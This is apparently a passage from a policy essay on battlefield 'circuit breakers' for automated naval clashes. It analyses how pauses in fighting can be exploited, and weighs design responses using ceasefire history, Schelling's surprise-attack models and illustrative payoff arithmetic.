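Drones also make monitoring harder, because they can attack without crossing the ground that observers are watching. In *What Would a Ceasefire in Ukraine Look Like?*, the Washington think tank CSIS expects violations in Ukraine to involve mass drone salvos more often than tanks driving across a demilitarised zone. Charap and colleagues accept that a demilitarised zone there might have to be much wider than earlier ones.

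Planners want to settle most of these terms before the fighting stops. In *Drawing a line* (2025), the Geneva Centre for Security Policy proposes an agreed and recorded ceasefire line, a buffer zone, further zones without heavy weapons, and a joint military commission through which Russian and Ukrainian officers could exchange information. Charap and colleagues also advise working on the details long before negotiations begin, because political leaders drew up the Minsk agreements in a hurry and under military pressure.

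### What a pause of minutes could borrow

None of these studies measured whether two sides held fire for ten minutes. Even a failed ceasefire of 65 days lasts more than 9,000 times as long. The percentages therefore do not apply to a circuit breaker, though some of the reasons behind them may.

Werner and Yuen's argument applies well to circuit breakers, which stop a clash whoever is winning, and early enough that neither side can be sure how the fighting would have ended. If the southern navy has just sunk two northern boats and expects to sink the rest, it has the same reason to resume fighting as an army that outsiders halted when it was about to win, even if the navy agreed to the breaker beforehand.

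Separating the forces is the easiest term to prepare. Both navies could program their boats to withdraw at least 1 kilometre from the middle of the strait whenever a pause begins. At 20 metres a second, a boat on the line would need 50 seconds, and radar would show whether it had gone. To give the defender time to respond, the empty zone must be at least this wide:

attacker's speed × exploitable window

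With the northern navy's window of seven minutes, a zone against boats would have to be 8.4 kilometres wide, but the strait is only 6 kilometres wide. If the northern boats kept their defences running and could respond within 30 seconds, 600 metres would be enough against boats and 1.8 kilometres against drones flying at 60 metres a second.

Artillery could fire across the 2-kilometre zones in Fortna's study, so those zones probably worked by preventing chance encounters and making an advance easy to see. No zone in the strait would stop a missile either, but both effects would be useful in a flash war that started with a collision or a misread warning shot. However, withdrawal can leave something worth defending unprotected. If the islet lies near the middle of the strait, the south could induce a pause and land a crew once the northern boats had left.

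Rules for machines have to be exact, which should help if detailed agreements do last longer. Human negotiators often find that one side reads a withdrawal deadline as the time to start leaving and the other as the time to be gone, and two teams of programmers could make the same mistake. If the rule gave boats two minutes to clear the zone, one navy's boats might set off at the last second while the other navy's software treated anything still there as an attacker. The navies could find such errors by running both programs in the same simulated clash.

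They could also set up a small joint commission in advance, with a duty officer on each side and a line that is always open. After an incident, the southern officer could report that a boat had malfunctioned and that the navy had shut it down, and the northern officer could lodge a complaint instead of recommending return fire, though they could not investigate in ten minutes. The officers could also extend the pause, but only if both agreed. The line would help most after a real accident, since a navy that had planned an attack could use it to falsely report a malfunction.

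Human monitors cannot arrive in time. In October 1973, some UN observers were already in Cairo when fighting resumed near Suez, but even they were too far away. A neutral body could instead anchor buoys with cameras, radar and microphones in the strait beforehand, much as Charap and colleagues propose for the Dnipro river and the Black Sea. The buoys could warn both navies when a boat moves into the empty zone and record who fired first.

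The warning would matter within the ten minutes. Other governments would use the record only afterwards, when deciding whom to blame. Fortna argues that fear of blame most affects states that depend on outside money, weapons or political support. A southern government that needed none of these might think the island worth the criticism.

The buoys could also provide information before any clash. Fortna suggests that a state planning to attack will be less willing to accept intrusive monitoring, so agreeing to it is a sign of peaceful intentions and withdrawing consent is a sign of hostile ones. Agreeing to a few buoys would be a weak sign, because an aggressor could accept them without giving up much. But if the southern navy ordered the buoys out of the strait, the northern navy would have reason to keep its boats alert.

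## What the cases share and where they differ

In six of the nine cases below, somebody intended the stop. The stop in Wuhan was an accident, and the one in San Francisco began as an accident. In China, a published rule triggered the stop as written, though probably nobody wanted it to.

| Case | Deliberate or accidental | Trigger | Who controlled the trigger | What stopped | What kept working | Exploit | What ended the window |
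|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tet, 1968 | Deliberate | Holiday date | Each side, for its own truce | About half of South Vietnam's army, on leave | American troops and the other half | Attack while soldiers were away | Soldiers' return over several days |
| Croatia, 1992–95 | Deliberate | Signed ceasefires | Both sides | Most fighting at the front | Training and arms supply | Rebuilding, then attack | Croatia's own offensives |
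| Suez, 1973 | Deliberate | UN deadline | UN Security Council | Very little at first | Both armies | Seizing ground around the deadline | American pressure and a UN force |
| Patriot, 2003 | Deliberate | Order after the Tornado's loss | American commanders | Launchers | Radars, computers and automatic mode | None known | Order to bring launchers to ready |
| China, 2016 | Automatic | Index down 5%, then 7% | Regulator's rule, which sellers could trip | Trading | News, and investors' decisions to sell | Apparent rush before the halt | Next day's opening |
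| Driving software, 2022 | Deliberate, as a test | Harmless objects near the road | Researchers | A simulated car | Its sensors | Induced halt | Nothing within half an hour, in one test |
| Polish trains, 2023 | Deliberate | Radio signal | Anyone with a suitable radio | Trains within range | Track and signals | Induced halt | Staff restarting the trains |
| San Francisco, 2025 | Accidental, then deliberate | Dark traffic lights, then Waymo's order | Cars' software, then Waymo | Some taxis, then the service | Most cars' ability to drive | None known | Answers from staff, and cars' return to depots |
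| Wuhan, 2026 | Accidental | Reportedly a lost cloud link | Cars' software | About 100 taxis | Nothing that could move them | None known | Removal of the cars |

A battlefield circuit breaker would involve an automatic trigger, two armed opponents and an attack on the side that stops, and no case combines all three. The armies at Tet, in Croatia and at Suez faced opponents but had no automatic trigger. China's stock market had an automatic trigger, but no enemy was involved. Brown, Gould and Hamilton concede that combat lacks the central control of a stock exchange.

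In every case where someone exploited a stop, they could predict or cause it. The stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan were unpredictable, but there was no enemy to exploit them, so these two cases cannot show that unpredictable stops are safer.

The cases also differ in who could end the window. Polish railway staff had trains moving again within hours, but Egypt's Third Army could not break out and had to wait for American pressure on Israel.

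### When a strike pays

Suppose that an attacker gains g points a minute against a fully halted opponent. If the opponent keeps a share d of its defence, the attacker gains only g(1 − d) a minute. The pause lasts T minutes, and the attacker expects a penalty of P points from retaliation, sanctions and lost allies. Striking pays if:

g(1 − d)T > P

With g = 2 and P = 20, an attacker gains overall from striking a defenceless opponent if the pause lasts more than 10 minutes. If the opponent keeps 80% of its defence, the pause must last more than 50 minutes. If the attacker must first cause the pause, P also includes the resources used to do so. Using decoys worth 5 points would raise these thresholds to 12.5 and 62.5 minutes.

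If the halted side may restart early, T measures the exploitable window rather than the full pause. The northern navy's window in the strait is seven minutes, so the south would gain 14 points and lose 20.

The strength of a defence during a pause depends on how much of it is actually on duty. At Tet, South Vietnam's orders required at least half of every unit to stay on full alert, according to the Australian Department of Veterans' Affairs' *S 5 Historical Notes*, but about three-quarters of the troops in the Mekong Delta went home. With the invented numbers, a strike becomes worthwhile after 20 minutes against half a defence and after about 13 minutes against a quarter.

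At Suez, the weak point was the penalty for violations. Burr describes Kissinger's words to the Israelis as a "virtual green light" for violations. If the penalty, P, is close to zero, almost any pause is long enough to exploit.

In the model, every minute of an attack is worth the same, but the first volley of a surprise attack may do most of the damage. If that volley alone brings 15 points and each minute brings 2 more, striking a defenceless opponent becomes worthwhile after two and a half minutes, so shortening the pause from ten minutes to five would not prevent the attack.

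It also assumes that the attacker knows the numbers. Suppose a pause lasts 30 minutes and the south thinks it equally likely that the north has kept 80% of its defence or none. If the south attacks, it loses 20 points either way, but gains 12 against the strong defence and 60 against none. On average it comes out 16 points ahead, so it attacks. If the north had shown that its defences were on, the south would have stayed in port. A navy that hides a strong defence during a pause may therefore invite the attack the defence was meant to deter.

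### Striking for fear of being struck

A navy might also strike during a pause only because it fears that the other is about to. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, written for the research organisation RAND, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether this fear could make two rational opponents drive each other into a war that neither wants.

In the version in Schelling (1980), *The Strategy of Conflict*, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other may be thinking the same.

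In Schelling's first model, these fears do not reinforce each other, although it seems they must. Peace is worth 1 point to each side. A successful surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim, and if both attack at once, each gets 0. Each side also has some chance of attacking when it should not, through irrationality or accident, and both sides know these chances.

Take a side that makes no such mistakes itself but faces an opponent with a 20% chance of attacking:

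waiting: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7

attacking: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4

It waits, but it would attack if the opponent's chance of attacking were 80%, because attacking would then be worth 0.1 and waiting −0.2. The two options are equal at 50%. When both sides' chances of attacking are below 50%, neither has a reason to attack and each can see that the other has none, so their fear of attack stops growing. If one chance is above 50%, one side attacks in self-defence, and the other foresees this and attacks too.

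A pause with defences switched off lowers the limit, because surprise works better against an opponent who cannot respond. If a successful surprise is worth 0.9 to the attacker and −0.9 to the victim, the limit falls to 10%, so two navies that could tolerate a 20% chance of an accidental attack in normal times could not tolerate it during the pause. If working defences cut the chance that a surprise succeeds to one in three, the limit rises to 70%.

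Schelling concluded from this that a side can gain by paying to improve its enemy's alert system, or by visibly weakening its own ability to attack by surprise. He compared the two sides to distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy one for him. In the strait, the north might therefore benefit from sending the south its own radar picture during a pause, though the south would have to trust that the picture was real.

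The spiral appears in Schelling's work when people act from nervousness or rely on imperfect warnings. A warning system can mistake a seagull for an attacking aircraft, or the reverse. A side that feels in more danger will set its system to react on less evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. That puts the other side in more danger, so it adjusts its system too.

For example, suppose each navy starts with a 4% chance of firing by mistake, and repeatedly resets its chance to 4% plus half of the other's current chance. The figure rises from 4% to 6%, then 7%, and eventually settles at 8%. If each navy instead added 1.2 times the other's chance, the figure would keep rising until somebody fired. Software could make these adjustments within seconds, whereas people might take days.

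Schelling's model also supports pauses. When both sides are above the limit, he wrote, they need a binding agreement, and something must forcibly postpone their moves long enough for them to reach one. A circuit breaker could force that delay, provided it stops both sides and the pause doesn't give either a new reason to strike.

### Which design response helps against which exploit

| Response | Exploit it reduces | What it may worsen |
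|---|---|---|
| Shorter pauses | Striking during the pause | Fighting resumes before people understand what happened |
| Active defences | Striking during the pause, and inducing one | An opponent can provoke a mistaken defensive shot |
| Authentication | Inducing a halt with a forged message | Jamming becomes the easier way to interfere |
| Several independent triggers | Inducing a halt by fooling one sensor | Advancing slowly without tripping the breaker |
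| Random triggers | Rushing to act before a known trigger, or staying just below it | An earlier rush, if the chance of a halt keeps rising |
| Staged restart | Provoking fire at the moment of restart | Striking a force that is still restarting |
| Monitoring | Cheating during the pause, or seizing ground around a deadline | Using the monitors' data to find targets |

Active defences help against more of the exploits than any other measure. They make a strike less rewarding and an induced halt less useful, and they weaken the urge to rush, because a navy caught by the halt loses less. Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, argued that a force able to survive an attack is better placed to deal with false alarms and mischief by outsiders. Such a force can wait to find out whether an alarm is real.

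In the strike model, halving the length of the pause halves the attacker's gain, and so does keeping half the defences running. But a pause has to last long enough for people to use it. On 23 October 1973, Nixon took 34 minutes to answer one hotline message from Brezhnev. With g = 2, an attacker would gain 68 points in that time against a defenceless opponent. To reduce that gain to the penalty of 20, the halted side would have to keep just over 70% of its defences running. So if governments are to talk during a pause, strong defences are close to a requirement.

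Authentication protects only against forged messages, and it can shift the danger to another kind of attack. In Industrial Cyber's *Cyber hackers target Polish rail network, cause operational disruptions*, Piotr Combik, who chaired a Polish working group on transport security, warned that losing contact with the new digital railway radio also triggers emergency braking. One control point in that system serves far more trains than an old stop signal could reach. An attacker who can no longer forge the alarm might therefore stop more trains by cutting the network. A navy would face the same problem if its boats stopped whenever they lost contact with the shore.

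Authentication and monitoring would have done little to help China's stock market in 2016, because the trigger was public and the index really had fallen. When the regulator suspended the circuit breaker, it said the rule had amplified the market's swings, BOFIT reported. Against this kind of rush to act before a halt, it helps more to make being caught by the halt less harmful, or to use a random trigger whose chance of tripping stays constant.

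The Patriot case is the best evidence for staged restart, since one order returned the launchers to a system still in automatic mode. Hawley thought that mode's main fault was that it was almost all or nothing, with few points at which the crew could influence a decision. The Army's inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to stop the missile after launch, a recommendation Hawley considered unfair. Stages before launch would have given the director more time to intervene than the few seconds available after it.

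Each stage also takes time. If three one-minute checks lengthen the northern navy's window from seven minutes to ten, the south's gain rises from 14 points to 20, the level at which a strike breaks even. Restoring self-defence first and offensive weapons last would avoid most of this increase.

Monitoring makes a penalty more likely. Suppose other governments would impose 30 points of sanctions on whoever broke a pause, but have only a 50% chance of identifying them. The expected penalty is 15 points. Cameras that raise the chance to 90% raise the expected penalty to 27. With g = 2, the gain from striking a defenceless navy then exceeds the expected penalty after 13.5 minutes instead of 7.5. If the governments would impose no sanctions, the expected penalty is zero with or without cameras.

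Some monitors also physically separate the two sides. In October 1973 Israel's foreign minister, Abba Eban, told the cabinet that the new UN emergency force would hold territory between the armies, which the existing observers did not, according to Israel State Archives' *We Must Understand That the Russians Will Not Permit Us to Destroy*. Keesing's Record of World Events noted that the Security Council barred its five permanent members from supplying the troops. This kept American and Soviet soldiers apart, but it also meant that no great power's army stood on the line. Buoys in the strait could do the observers' job but could not hold territory as the emergency force would.

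### The central trade-off

A trigger that is hard to set off falsely may also miss real escalation. Schelling similarly argued that, on a fixed budget, making a warning system less prone to one kind of error makes it more prone to the other.

Suppose that a sensor has a 90% chance of recognising a real flash war and a 10% chance of mistaking a minor clash for one. The navies could fit several such sensors, each working independently, and choose how many must agree:

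| Rule for halting | Chance of halting a flash war | Chance of halting a minor clash |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 90% | 10% |
| Both of two sensors | 81% | 1% |
| Either of two sensors | 99% | 19% |
| At least two of three sensors | 97.2% | 2.8% |

Requiring two sensors to agree cuts false halts by about 90%, but the breaker then misses almost one flash war in five. Suppose that ten out of 1,000 clashes would become flash wars. A single sensor would stop nine of them and cause 99 false halts. Two sensors that must agree would stop 8.1 on average and cause about ten false halts. The stricter rule is better only if a missed flash war does less than 99 times as much harm as a false halt, and a war between two states could easily do more than that.

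Requiring two of three sensors to agree does better on both counts than relying on one, because the navies have bought more equipment. But the improvement depends on the sensors failing independently, and the Patriot radars in April 2003 may not have done so. Extra sensors also wouldn't expose a feint that uses real drones.

An opponent also changes how many false halts occur. Andrzej Bartosiewicz, who led an association of Polish security officers, told Industrial Cyber that the railway operator recorded several hundred misuses of the stop signal in a normal year. A railway can tolerate this because most misuses cause only delays. A navy whose boats froze several hundred times a year would probably disconnect the breaker. Scharre, writing for CNAS, considered the loss of trust in Patriot after its two mistaken shootings more damaging than the shootings.

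The navies could ease the trade-off by making false halts less harmful. If working defences cut the harm from each false halt to a fifth, the stricter rule in the example is better only when a missed flash war does less than about 20 times the harm of a false halt without those defences, down from 99 times. The navies could then accept a more sensitive trigger. They could also use a sensitive trigger for a mild restriction, such as barring fire across the middle of the strait, and a stricter trigger for a complete stop to attacks. But the two triggers would have to measure different things. Otherwise, both commanders could tell from the mild restriction that the complete stop was close, as traders could from the 5% halt in China.
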